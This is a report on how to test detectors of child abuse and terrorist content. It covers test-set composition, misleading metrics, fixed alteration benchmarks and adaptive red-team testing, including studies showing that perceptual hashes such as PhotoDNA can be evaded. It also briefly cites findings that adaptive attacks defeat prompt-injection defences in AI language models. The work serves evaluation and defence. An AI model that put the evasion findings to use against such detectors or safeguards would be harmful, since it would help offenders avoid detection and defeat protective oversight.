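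For CSEA content, PUBLIC thought that legal limits had effectively ruled out the endpoint model and that the managed model might be the most appropriate. It considered endpoint testing possible for terrorist and lawful material. This would save money, but a developer who receives the test items could keep them and train on them, making the next test much less informative. Ofcom could reduce this risk by using new items each time, if it could find enough.

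These remain designs because Ofcom decided in May 2026 not to require independent testing for now. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) summarises the reasons as legal, technical and cost concerns.

### Choosing what goes into the set

In its December 2024 consultation, Ofcom described the data it would need if it tested detectors independently. It proposed combining illegal items, labelled by kind of harm, with lawful ones, which it calls benign. It would consider using public datasets, collections made to order by contractors, and information it has the power to demand from companies. For some CSEA content, it might need special agreements with law enforcement.

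Ofcom wanted the mix to reflect that nearly everything on most services is lawful, but it also expected to include a higher proportion of illegal items than a typical service has. A fully realistic mix seems impractical. If one upload in 100,000 is illegal, a test set with 1,000 illegal items would need about 100 million lawful ones.

Adding illegal items doesn't distort the detection rate or the false positive rate, because the tester calculates the first from illegal items alone and the second from lawful items alone. It does distort precision, the share of flagged items that really are illegal. The detector in the earlier example flagged 90 illegal uploads and about 50,000 lawful ones, so its precision was about 0.2%. On a test set that is half illegal, its precision would be 99.4%. A seller who quotes only the 99.4% figure is being very misleading, even though the arithmetic is correct.

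The National Crime Agency asked for test sets to have explicit ratios of lawful to illegal items. Ofcom doubted a fixed ratio was necessary, though it agreed the balance needed careful thought. Publishing the ratio would address most of the agency's concern, since a buyer could then recalculate the detector's precision for a particular service.

Ofcom also wanted a higher proportion of lawful items that resemble illegal ones, which it calls near neighbours. Besides pornography, its examples include religious material, a near neighbour of some terrorism content. Extra near neighbours give a better measure of the mistakes that detectors are most likely to make, but they also raise the overall false positive rate. The tester can correct for this by measuring each group separately and weighting the results:

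F = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + wₖFₖ,

where Fᵢ is the false positive rate in group i and wᵢ is that group's share of the lawful uploads on the service. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 3% of adult pornography and 0.01% of everything else. On a service where pornography makes up 2% of lawful uploads, the overall rate is about 0.07%. On an adult site where it makes up 90%, the rate is 2.7%. A test set with equal numbers from the two groups would give 1.5%, which is wrong for both services.

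Ofcom proposed using stratified sampling to control the mix. Testers would divide a large source into groups, called strata, and draw the same proportion from each, or a larger proportion from groups they wanted to examine closely, such as near neighbours. The groups could be based on subject matter or technical properties, such as whether the pictures in a CSEA collection are greyscale.

The National Crime Agency asked for testing on real, synthetic, partly synthetic and indeterminate images, which would add four more groups. The "indeterminate" label is useful because, if analysts had to guess, they would class some AI-generated images as real and obscure any difference in the detector's performance. The agency also told Ofcom that testing every detector on the same data, including real CSAM, could help build trust in the results, and asked who would supply, check and store that data lawfully.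 Under Ofcom's final advice, developers choose their own test data and submit evidence of its quality, so two detectors with the same advertised detection rate may have been tested very differently.

### How a test set can mislead

**Overlap with training data** makes a detector look better than it is. Suppose 40% of the test images were also in the training data, and the detector catches 99% of those but only 75% of new images. The test would show a detection rate of about 85%, ten points higher than the detector's rate on new images.

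The usual protection is a withheld test set, which nobody uses during development. Withholding one is unusually difficult for CSAM because so few lawful collections exist. Ofcom acknowledged that if it couldn't get several separate collections of indecent images, it might test classifiers largely on the data used to train them. One remedy it suggested was to test the detector again before issuing a Technology Notice, using material collected after the developer had submitted the detector.

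Whoever holds the data should put each series of abuse images entirely in either the training set or the test set. A series may show the same child in the same room, so if it is split, the test half may be easy for a classifier trained on the other half. Removing exact duplicates doesn't prevent this. Developers can also learn about a withheld test set from repeated results, even if they never see an item in it. If a company submits 30 versions of a detector and keeps the one with the highest score, part of that score may be due to luck with that particular set.

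Mislabelled items matter most when the promised error rate is very low. If a set of 100,000 supposedly lawful images contains 20 illegal ones, a detector that correctly flags all 20 and wrongly flags ten others will appear to have 30 false positives, three times the true number. Reviewers should recheck every flagged item in the lawful set before anyone calculates the false positive rate. With CSAM, only an authorised body can do this safely, because some of the "false positives" may be illegal.

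Hash databases contain errors. One respondent told Ofcom about multiple wrong classifications and false positives in external databases such as GIFCT's. A tester who treats every entry as illegal would give a hash-matching detector credit for repeating the database's mistakes.

Ofcom proposed checking a random sample of large collections, since inspecting every item may not be feasible. If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen items and find no wrong labels, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. That would be reassuring for a detection rate of 90%, but far from enough to support a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000.

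**Stale content** may give a detector a high score for recognising what offenders used to post. Several companies warned PUBLIC that outdated or mismatched test data would produce misleading scores. Ofcom expected to update its sets as new kinds of data appeared and the content people normally post changed, but it would have to collect and check one type of data at a time, such as images or text. Updating makes results from different years harder to compare. If a detector scores 90% on the 2025 set and 84% on the 2026 set, it may have got worse or the set may have become harder. The tester can separate these effects by running the 2025 version of the detector on both sets.

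**Missing languages and groups of victims** are harder to notice because a good overall score can hide them. If 980 of 1,000 illegal messages are in English and 20 are in Welsh, a text detector that misses every Welsh message can still score 98%. Reporting each language separately would expose the failure, but 20 messages are too few for a precise result. If the detector caught 18, its true detection rate for Welsh could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. The same problems apply to images of children from an ethnic group or age range that is rare in the collection.

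Stratified sampling can't supply items that the source doesn't contain. Testers could translate English messages, but translations may lack the slang and indirect wording that make real messages hard to detect. A better option is to ask hotlines and police forces in other countries to run the same detector on their own collections and share only the counts, which avoids moving illegal material across borders. If a language or group has no test items, testers can't report a detection rate for it and should list it as untested.

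## Testing on a fixed set of altered items

The simplest way to test a detector against evasion is to prepare a set of altered items in advance and count how many it flags. Every detector gets the same items, and nobody changes them in response to the results. A fixed-alteration test is therefore easy to repeat and good for comparing detectors, but offenders can alter material in ways the set doesn't include.

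### Preparing and running the test

The tester starts from the categories of evasion that the seller's claim covers. For altered copies, the tester chooses several kinds of alteration and applies each one to the same source images. If each kind used different sources, a low score might only mean that those sources were harder to match. The set should also include unaltered copies. A hash-matching detector that misses those probably has a fault in its list or set-up, which should be fixed before anything else is measured.

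Each kind of alteration needs testing at several strengths, with exact settings so that other testers can reproduce them. The lightest might resemble what an app does to a photo, and the heaviest should leave the content barely recognisable to people. Combinations need their own tests because their effect can't be predicted by adding up the effects of each alteration. Papakipos, Tolias and colleagues (2022), in *Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge*, found that each extra alteration lowered scores by more than the one before it.

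Reviewers then check that each altered item still meets the survival condition, for example that a trained analyst would still judge it illegal. Skipping this step can distort the result a lot. Suppose a detector flags 56 of 100 heavily altered images, but reviewers find that 30 no longer show anything illegal, and the detector flagged 6 of those 30. Its real detection rate is 50 out of 70, or 71%, not 56%. The reviewers should not have seen the originals, because people recognise an image more easily when they know what to look for.

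Next, the tester runs the detector at the threshold it uses in service, on both the altered items and a set of lawful near neighbours. The results for altered copies might look like this, with invented numbers and 500 images per cell:

| | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary handling | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| Deliberate edits | 96% | 85% | 58% |
| Both together | 93% | 80% | 47% |

The average of the nine cells is 83%, but the detector misses more than half of the images in the hardest cell. Suppose it also wrongly flags 0.9% of adult pornography and 0.01% of other lawful images at this threshold. An ordinary photo-sharing service might be able to loosen the threshold to catch more heavily altered copies, but an adult site probably couldn't, because it would already be flagging almost 1 in 100 of its lawful uploads.

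Testers often have too few images to fill in such a table. In the data that Papakipos and colleagues analysed, only 132 images had a single alteration. That is about four for each of the 31 kinds of alteration, too few to measure each kind precisely.

A fuller report would give results at several thresholds. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) does this with a million images, plotting detection against false positives for each alteration. The false positive rate was too small to measure, so the researchers calculated it from a formula. That formula depends on assumptions about how the hashes of unrelated images differ, and near neighbours are the images most likely to violate those assumptions, so testers should still run the detector on near neighbours and count the false positives.

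### Meta's image and video challenges

The main public examples of tests on a fixed set of altered items are two competitions that Meta, Facebook's parent company, ran in 2021 and 2023. Both used lawful material in place of terrorist or abuse material, so they measure copy matching in general and don't measure how well classifiers detect new abuse material. The results are now mostly of historical interest, though researchers still use the data.

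*The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (Douze, Tolias and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition in which entrants received one million reference images and had to find altered copies of them among 50,000 other images. Only 10,000 were copies. The other 40,000 were distractors with no original in the reference set, included because most uploads to a real service match nothing on its list. Human editors made about 40% of the copies, and software made the rest.

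Entrants developed their systems on one set of 50,000 images from June to October 2021. They then had 48 hours to submit results for a second set, which included kinds of alteration missing from the first.

Each entry was a list of suspected matches with a confidence score for each. The organisers sorted the list by confidence and calculated its micro average precision:

µAP = p(1)Δr(1) + p(2)Δr(2) + … + p(N)Δr(N),

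where p(i) is the share of the first i matches that are correct and Δr(i) is the rise in the detection rate when match i joins the list. Suppose there are four copies to find, and an entry lists a correct match, another correct match, a wrong one and a third correct one. Each correct match raises the detection rate by a quarter, so the score is (1 + 1 + 0.75) ÷ 4, or about 69%. The entry loses points for the copy it never found and for ranking a wrong match above a correct one.

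According to Schlauch's *Meet the winners of the Image Similarity Challenge*, 1,236 people signed up and more than 200 submitted solutions. In the matching track, where systems could compare pairs of images directly, the winner scored 83.3% on the final set. The strongest official baseline scored 27.6%, according to *D²LV* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2021), the winning team's own account. However, the winning system combined 33 models and needed about 900 gigabytes of memory to represent the reference images.

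The descriptor track is a better guide to hash matching. Entrants had to reduce each image to at most 256 numbers, and the organisers compared images only by the distance between those numbers. The prize winner scored 63.5%. Another team scored 74.2% but couldn't release its system under an open licence, so it was ineligible for a prize. Companies that sell detectors or run them on their own services may stay out of public competitions for similar reasons, so the leaderboards may leave out some of the best systems.

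Scores on the development set predicted the final scores poorly. The matching winner's score fell from 90.1% to 83.3%, and some other teams' scores fell by more than 30 points, even though all the entrants knew that unfamiliar alterations were coming. A developer who has only tested on a familiar list should expect a drop too, and can't tell from the development score how large it will be.

The ranking also depended on the scoring rule. Micro average precision measures performance across all thresholds, but a service has to choose one. If each system had used a threshold at which 90% of its matches were correct, the winner would have found 73.1% of the copies, fewer than the runner-up (79.2%) and the fifth-placed team (75.6%).

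A larger reference set makes the same detector less precise. Douze and colleagues give the example of a system that correctly matches 6,000 copies and makes 1,500 wrong matches against one million references, so 80% of its matches are correct. Against ten million references, with no more copies to find, it would make about 15,000 wrong matches, and only 29% would be correct. Facebook was then comparing billions of uploads a day with hundreds of millions of images. A service of that size has to set a much stricter threshold than the competition suggests, so it will miss more copies.

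A system that scored low in the competition may still detect everyday copies. The organisers made the alterations harder than those Facebook usually saw, and adjusted them until the baselines scored between 10% and 40%. The *Image Similarity Challenge 2021 recap* (2022) reports that some matches counted as wrong were really copies, because the organisers hadn't removed all the duplicates from their data. Others were hard to judge, such as two frames from the same burst of photos.

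In the video competition, entrants searched about 40,000 reference videos. The final set contained 8,015 videos, 1,840 of which included copied footage (Pizzi, Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues, 2023, *The 2023 Video Similarity Dataset and Challenge*). The organisers again held back some alterations for the final set. They also added pairs of videos that looked alike but weren't copies, such as two cyclists filmed at the same spot. The winning team scored 87.2% for finding copies, against a baseline of 60.5%. On the harder task of also locating the copied footage within each video, it scored 91.5%, against a baseline of 44.1%.

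Forty-eight teams entered the first phase of the copy-finding track, but ten qualified for the final, which required working code that reproduced their results. Five of the ten beat the baseline. The same three teams led both tracks in the same order, which suggests their advantage was real. But when Pizzi and colleagues recalculated the copy-finding scores without the distractors, the order of those three changed, so a test made up only of altered copies might have had a different winner.

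Two of the three finalists also used a shortcut. All the copied videos in the fixed test set had been edited in some way, so these teams trained a model to recognise edited videos and filtered out the rest. This was within the rules and raised their scores, but Pizzi and colleagues say it wouldn't be realistic in practice, where some copies show few signs of editing.

### Later image benchmarks

The best published scores on the 2021 images have risen only slightly since the competition. *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection* (Lu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) reports 85.6% on the final set for direct comparison and 65.8% for descriptors, each 2.3 points above the prize-winning score. The descriptor score is still well below the 74.2% that the ineligible team reached in 2021.

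Look-alike images remain a much bigger problem. Lu and colleagues also tested their method on NDEC, a benchmark that adds lawful look-alikes to the 2021 data. At a threshold where 90% of matches were correct, the method found 36.8% of the copies in NDEC, compared with 80.0% in the final 2021 set. The two tests used somewhat different versions of the system, but NDEC takes its alterations from the 2021 data, so the look-alikes probably account for most of the drop. This is a strong reason to report a CSAM detector's results on look-alikes beside every detection rate.

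Members of the team that won the 2021 matching track later built *AnyPattern* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests how well detectors handle unfamiliar alterations. It uses 90 kinds of alteration for training and a separate 10 for testing. They argue that earlier benchmarks gave over-optimistic results because developers could train on the same alterations used in the test. Existing methods performed poorly on the ten new kinds. Training on the other 90 raised the score by 27 points, and giving the system a few examples of the new kinds when it ran added another 17. Training on a wide range of alterations therefore helps with unfamiliar ones, but a service can only get the second gain if it has already found some examples of the new alterations.

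### Paired test cases for text

Text detectors need a different kind of fixed set, because changing a few words can turn an illegal message into a lawful one. The best-known examples concern hate speech. Their results don't carry over to detectors of terrorist or CSEA content, but the method could.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a suite of 29 functional tests for hate speech detectors, each of which checks one ability. They chose the abilities by reviewing earlier research and interviewing people from civil society groups, then wrote short test cases and had annotators check the labels. Many tests come in contrasting pairs. For example, one might check whether a detector flags hate that includes swearing, and the other whether it ignores harmless swearing. Other cases quote hateful remarks to condemn them.

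The pairs reveal detectors that react to single words. Suppose a suite has 100 hateful messages and 100 harmless ones, all containing the same word. A keyword filter for that word flags all 200, so it catches every hateful message but also wrongly flags every harmless one. This failure could easily go unnoticed in a test set made up mostly of unrelated lawful messages.

Röttger and colleagues found critical weaknesses in models that were close to the state of the art and in two popular commercial products. They tested the models of 2020, so anyone choosing a detector now would have to run the tests again.

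*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the suite to ten languages, with 27 tests for each language except Mandarin, which has 25. The full set contains 36,582 cases. Native speakers wrote the new cases instead of simply translating the English ones, and the researchers dropped the tests on reclaimed slurs because most of the other languages had no direct equivalent. A suite for terrorist text would need the same care, since a translated slogan may be one that nobody uses.

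HatemojiCheck applies the same approach to hate expressed with emoji, which is closer to coded language because a picture can replace the word that a filter searches for. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) shows that functional tests also work on general-purpose language models. A language model's answers can depend on how the service words its instructions and may vary between runs, so the tester has to use the service's own instructions, record the model version and run each case several times.

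A suite for terrorist text might pair a post urging people to join a banned group with a news report that quotes it. Experts can write such cases, so they don't need a large collection of real posts, although they would need legal advice about what they may write and share. A bigger difficulty is that HateCheck's harmless cases are unambiguously harmless, whereas many of the hardest decisions about terrorist content concern posts on which careful reviewers disagree. A suite of clear cases would show whether a detector classifies those correctly, but would give a buyer little information about how it handles the disputed ones.

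### What a good score is worth

Fixed sets are most useful for comparing two detectors, because both are tested on the same items. Suppose detector A flags 900 of 1,000 altered images and detector B flags 880. The tester should look at the images that only one of them flagged. If A alone caught 40 and B alone caught 20, a split that uneven would happen only about 1% of the time between equally good detectors. If A alone caught 110 and B alone caught 90, the same difference of 20 could easily be due to chance. Developers can use the same comparison to check that an update hasn't made a detector worse.

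A fixed set also helps catch failures on simple alterations. Papakipos and colleagues found that some otherwise strong entries did badly on simple alterations that other entries handled well, probably because the developers had left those alterations out of the training data. An average score can hide such a gap for years, though it is easy to fix once someone notices it.

A fixed set overstates how well a detector resists evasion. Once developers know the list of alterations, they can train on it, and the score then reflects how well they prepared for that list. They may do this without intending to cheat, since training on known alterations is a sensible way to improve a detector. Keeping some kinds of alteration secret helps, as the drops in the image competition show, but testers can only hold back alterations they have thought of.

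Alterations that testers prepare in advance are also not aimed at the detector under test. The final image set of 2021 included some pictures the organisers had altered to confuse particular AI models. These alterations did little to hinder detection overall, and Papakipos and colleagues suggest this may be partly because they targeted the wrong models. An offender who can see which uploads a service blocks can tailor alterations to that service's detector.

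Success against one sort of alteration also doesn't guarantee success against another. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) reports that making a hash function harder to evade deliberately doesn't necessarily make it better at handling ordinary edits, so a buyer needs separate results for each.

### The case for a shared CSAM benchmark

Researchers who compare perceptual hashes often choose their own images and alterations, so detection rates from different papers are as hard to compare as those from different suppliers. Common test data would make the figures comparable, and both Videntifier and the National Crime Agency raised this idea with Ofcom.

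Shared benchmarks already exist for lawful media. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) offers one for images, audio and video under an open licence. The closest equivalent for child protection is *PHVSpec*, a white paper from the Tech Coalition, an industry group. It defines a benchmark for video hashing, gives results for several systems, and aims in part to let third parties repeat the tests. Its contributors include a research team at the University of Massachusetts Amherst as well as Meta, Microsoft and Videntifier. The companies know the practical problems well, but they also develop or sell hashing systems, so someone independent should help choose which alterations the benchmark includes.

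The law is the most obvious obstacle to a benchmark that uses real CSAM, because an authorised body would have to run every detector. Developers would never receive the images, which would prevent them from training on the test set but also make it hard for them to challenge a result they thought was wrong.

The organisers must also decide whether to publish the alterations. If they release the full list, developers will train on it and offenders will learn what the test leaves out, but if they keep it secret, outsiders can't judge whether the test was fair or difficult enough. A reasonable compromise would be to publish a set of altered lawful images for routine comparison and keep a second set, with real material and some undisclosed alterations, at an authorised body. A large gap between a detector's scores on the two sets would be a warning that its developer had trained it too closely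 on the public set.

A single ranking would also be hard to interpret, because detectors do different jobs. REPHRAIN's *Towards a Framework for Evaluating CSAM Prevention Detection Tools in E2EE Environments* describes a UK research centre's plans to evaluate five government-funded prototypes independently. The centre had to allow for several differences, including those between hash matching and AI and between known and new material. A shared benchmark would need a separate results table for each job.

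Someone would also have to keep paying for the test set. TRECVID, an earlier series of competitions in detecting copied videos, ran from 2008 to 2012 and ended because entrants had reached nearly perfect scores. Seven years later, Facebook still failed to block about 300,000 copies of the Christchurch video at upload.

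## Testing with people and programs that adapt

An offender whose upload fails can change it and try again, so a detector's score on a fixed set of altered items is weak evidence of how it will perform against repeated attempts. In an adaptive test, the testers also use the detector's response to each attempt to choose the next one.

The two kinds of test can give very different results for the same detector. Suppose a detector withstands 49 kinds of alteration but misses every image altered in a fiftieth way. A fixed test that uses all 50 kinds equally gives a detection rate of 98%. An offender with ten attempts per image, trying a different kind each time, would find the fiftieth by the fifth image at the latest and could then use it on every later image. The detector would stop at most four out of 200 images.

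*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that protections for AI language models that passed fixed tests often failed adaptive ones. Those protections do a different job from abuse detectors, so the failure rates don't apply to detectors, but a developer who has only run fixed tests should take the pattern seriously.

### Origins and current guidance

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) is the usual reference for adaptive testing. It sets out principles for testing defences against deliberately misleading inputs, and was written because most papers that proposed such defences soon turned out to have tested them badly.

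A test should start with a precise statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do, because otherwise no experiment could contradict the developer's claim. The tester should then assume that the attacker knows how the system works. Developers may keep some things secret, but a secret should be easy to replace after a leak and impossible to work out by querying the system. An encryption key meets both conditions, but a hash function is hard to replace because a new one would probably need a new hash list.

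Above all, testers should design their attacks for the particular defence they are testing. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to ready-made attacks "necessary but not sufficient", because people developed those attacks against other systems. Developers who have spent months making a defence work must then try as hard as they can to break it, which is difficult and a good reason to bring in outsiders.

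The 2019 paper also contains a long checklist, but warns against following it blindly, because some useless defences would probably pass every item and some of the strongest then known failed a few. Much of the checklist assumes that attackers make tiny changes to an image. Carlini and colleagues call that assumption highly limited, and note that someone disguising malicious software only needs it to keep working. An offender altering an abuse image is in a similar position.

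Later guidance has kept the principles and added to them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) evaluates a series of published defences and reports the steps in the order they happened, without tidying them up. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still takes its evaluation principles from the 2019 paper. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), about Google's AI models, uses fixed attacks as a baseline and then tests with attacks that take the defence into account. *The Attacker Moves Second* encourages companies to keep using human testers and to give them details of every defence in the system.

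### Running the test

The hypothetical company claims to stop 90% of altered copies when the offender has ten attempts per image, can see which attempts the service blocks and has no copy of the detector. To test this, the evaluator first freezes the detector's version, threshold and hash list. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence has been completely specified. Testers cannot build such an attack if the developer keeps adjusting the detector during the test.

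The evaluator then sets what the testers know and how many attempts they have. One group should work within the claim's limits, because getting past the detector on the hundredth attempt doesn't disprove a claim about ten attempts. A second group should have a private copy of the detector and its design documents. If the first group gets 8% of images through and the second gets 70% through, the claim holds, but the buyer learns how much the detector's resistance to evasion depends on keeping it secret.

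Both groups should use people as well as programs. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, an automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of cases, while the human testers collectively succeeded in all of them. The comparison favors the humans because it combines the results of many people and sets them against those of one program. Still, a company relying on the program alone would have missed almost a third of the failures in these cases.

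The stopping rules also have to be written down before testing starts. Testing on an image might end when a tester gets it past the detector or runs out of attempts, and the whole round might end after two weeks. Without such rules, a developer can stop the test while the results look good, or tired testers can give up early and make the detector seem stronger than it is.

Each apparent success then goes to reviewers who don't work for the developer or the testing team. They judge whether the item is still the same kind of harmful material. If it isn't, the evaluator doesn't count it as an evasion, but it should still use up an attempt, as it would for a real offender. Reviewers should also see some items the detector caught, mixed in at random, so they can't tell which decisions would help or hurt the developer.

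It is important to record how many attempts each success took. Here are invented results for two detectors, each tested on 200 images:

| Attempts allowed per image | Images past detector A | Images past detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | 3 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 22 | 70 |

With ten attempts per image, both detectors stop 90% of images, so both would meet the company's claim. With 30 attempts, A still stops 89% but B stops only 65%. B looked better at first, but its testers then learned how to beat it. Evaluators should therefore let testers continue past the limit in the claim and report the extra results separately. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that doubling the effort no longer raises the testers' success rate. A would probably pass this check, and B would fail it.

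Results from several testers need combining image by image. Suppose three testers each work on the same 100 images and get 20, 15 and 10 through. Going by the best tester, the detection rate is 80%. But if the three succeeded on entirely different images, offenders who shared what they knew could get 45 through, and the rate is only 55%. Write s(i, a) = 1 if the detector stops every attempt by tester a on image i, and 0 otherwise. For N images, the combined rate is

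D = (1/N) Σᵢ minₐ s(i, a),

which counts an image as stopped only if every tester failed on it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends scoring of this kind. Three testers with ten attempts each make up to 30 attempts per image, so the evaluator should compare the combined rate with a claim about 30 attempts and use each tester's own rate for a claim about ten.

After the test, the developer repairs the detector and the evaluator tests it again. Replaying the attacks that succeeded shows whether the repair stops them, but they are now a fixed test that doesn't adapt to the repair. The 2018 paper says that an attack on a modified defence has to take the modification into account, so the next testers should know what the developer changed. They should also be new people, because the first team will tend to return to ideas that worked before, which the developer has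 just dealt with.

### Four rounds against a hate speech detector

The best-documented example of repeated testing and repair concerns hate speech. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, trained a model on 11 existing datasets and asked trained annotators to write entries it would get wrong, either hateful text it would miss or harmless text it would flag. They then added those entries to the training data, trained a new model and repeated the process. The four rounds produced 41,255 entries.

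| Round | Entries | Share the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,157 | 54.7% |
| 2 | 9,996 | 34.3% |
| 3 | 9,950 | 27.8% |
| 4 | 10,152 | 27.7% |

The error rate halved, but nearly all of the fall came in the first two repairs. Vidgen and colleagues point out that the annotators were getting better too, so the model may have kept improving even though the final error rate was flat. Testing the models on the same entries helps to separate the two effects. On the round 4 test entries, the round 1 model scored 60.9 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed hate and false alarms. The round 3 model scored 74.8 and the round 4 model scored 76.0. So the models improved a lot, but the last repair added only about one point.

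In round 2, the model did well on test entries by the same annotators whose work had trained it. Its performance dropped substantially when the researchers held back some annotators' entries from training and tested on those, because it had partly learned the habits of particular writers. From then on, about half of each test set came from people whose work was not in the training data.

Some kinds of hate remained hard to detect. Over the last three rounds, the models misclassified 55.4% of entries supporting hateful groups, people or events, compared with 18.2% of threatening entries. The supportive entries are the closest to terrorist propaganda, but there were only 207 of them, and many probably had nothing to do with terrorism.

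The reviewers also agreed less as the entries became more realistic. Their agreement on original entries fell from 0.82 in round 2 to 0.52 in round 4, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some of the model's later "errors" may therefore be cases on which careful people disagree. Anyone running such rounds on terrorist content should expect the same problem and report disputed items separately.

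Only part of this was strictly adaptive testing. Annotators wrote half the entries in rounds 2 to 4 without seeing the model's response, by making small edits to other entries that reversed their meaning. The researchers also report that accuracy on HateCheck, the fixed suite of paired test cases, rose from 60% to 95%. However, in round 2 they had given annotators a list of known weak points similar to the ones HateCheck tests, so the suite wasn't a fully independent test.

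Repeated rounds of testing and repair are a good way to improve a detector, but later results give little reason to think that developers can continue until testers find no new ways to evade it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, human testers beat every defence they faced, even with limited information and feedback. Vidgen's final model, after three repairs, still got more than a quarter of new entries wrong.

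### Opposite verdicts on the same hash functions

Two recent studies of perceptual hashes seem to contradict each other. Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, tested Microsoft's PhotoDNA, Meta's PDQ and Apple's NeuralHash and reported "significant robustness". Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, called PhotoDNA "unreliable" after evading it with success rates at or near 100%. They made very different assumptions:

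| | Madden and colleagues | Deryck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed knowledge | Sees the hash of each image submitted, up to about 5,000 times per image | Knows the full algorithm |
| Limit on visible change | 0.1 on a scale of average change per pixel | The image looks the same to a person |
| Threshold for success | New hash differs from the original in more than 30% of its digits | New hash is far from the original |

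The studies' findings on PhotoDNA are closer than their summaries suggest. Both give services reason to doubt that PhotoDNA would stop a determined offender. Under Madden's conditions, the most effective program got 92% of 100 test images past PhotoDNA, while success rates were at most 28% against NeuralHash and 1% against PDQ. "Significant robustness" therefore describes the PDQ result well but not the PhotoDNA result.

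The PDQ result depends heavily on the number of attempts. Madden and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 73% of images evaded PDQ under the same limit on visible change, with up to eight million attempts instead of 5,000. They consider a small number of attempts more realistic. That is reasonable for a detector on a server, where even 5,000 attempts per image is generous, but not for one that offenders can run at home.

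Their limit on visible change also favours the detector, because offenders don't have to keep to it. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2019 that a system that fails on small changes will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions, where even a system that withstands small changes may fail. PhotoDNA is therefore likely to fail against real offenders, and PDQ may also fail against them despite its success in the test.

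The threshold also favours the detector. Madden and colleagues counted an evasion as successful only if the altered image's hash was about as far from the original's as an unrelated image's hash would be. Many services would stop matching well before that distance, so more of the altered images would get past them.

They also proposed a defence that randomly flips a tenth of the digits in each hash. It cut the highest success rate against PhotoDNA from 92% to 27%. But they measured this by rerunning two of the programs they had already used, so by the 2018 definition it was a fixed test of the defence. An attacker who knew about the random flips might succeed more often.

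Thresholds matter just as much for false alarms. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran PhotoDNA on unaltered photographs of celebrities' faces without using any knowledge of its design. They estimated that in a set of 100 million faces, 0.51% would match at least one different image at a threshold of 150, on a scale unrelated to Madden's, and 16.1% would at 175. Two honest testers who chose those thresholds would therefore have reported rates that differed by a factor of about 30. Photographs of celebrities facing the camera probably resemble each other more than typical uploads do, so the rates on a real service could be much lower.

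The researchers told Microsoft about the PhotoDNA weaknesses in October 2025. *The Ongoing Crypto Wars* (Preneel, 2026) reports that Microsoft called them "known limitations" of perceptual hashing, not a security vulnerability, and said that perceptual hashing was never meant to offer cryptographic guarantees. Microsoft apparently does not dispute the result, and CyberInsider reports that the company confirmed that at least some of the attacks work on the version now in use. Microsoft's *How we use technology to detect harmful content* describes PhotoDNA as one layer alongside classifiers, user reports and human review. Using it this way is sensible, but a buyer would then need evidence that the other layers catch what PhotoDNA misses.

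The dispute is now part of an argument about EU law. *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), an open letter with 594 signatories on 1 December, cites the PhotoDNA work in opposing the scanning of private messages and describes all widely deployed perceptual hashes as easy to circumvent. The letter isn't independent confirmation, since Preneel is one of its press contacts and Leblanc-Albarel signed it. Its claim is well supported for PhotoDNA when the offender knows the algorithm, but Madden's results suggest that PDQ on a guarded server is not easy to circumvent.

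### What a failed search proves

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", because the developer has to show that no attack works. Testers can't try everything, so how much they learn from finding no attack depends on how well they searched. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an adversary looking for it might find it quickly.

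A simple calculation shows how much the quality of the search matters. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the detector has a serious weakness, and let s be the chance that the testers would find it if it existed. If they find nothing, the probability of a weakness falls to

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps).

Suppose the probability p that the detector has a weakness is 80% before testing, which seems fair given the record of past defences. If the testers had a 90% chance of finding a weakness that exists and found none, the probability falls to about 29%. If they had only a 30% chance, it falls to about 74%, so the buyer has learned very little.

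An evaluator can estimate how likely testers are to find a weakness by planting some. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a new attack on deliberately broken models to check that it works. An evaluator could give the testers ten weakened copies of a detector without saying what is wrong with them. A team that finds the fault in nine of the ten deserves more trust than one that finds it in three. The estimate will probably be too high, because faults that someone thought of planting are likely to be easier to find than faults nobody has thought of.

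Other checks take less work. The testers' success rate should rise as they get more attempts and more freedom to change the image, and it should reach 100% when that freedom is unlimited. If the detector still flags a copy that testers have reduced to a blank rectangle, the test set-up is faulty, and their earlier failures to evade the detector are not evidence that it is robust.

A successful search is easier to interpret than a failed one, but it doesn't always disprove a claim. The company promised to stop 90% of altered copies, so a tester who gets one image through has found something to repair but hasn't shown that the promise is false. The evaluator needs to test enough images to tell whether the true detection rate is below 90%.

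### Law, secrecy and the testers' welfare

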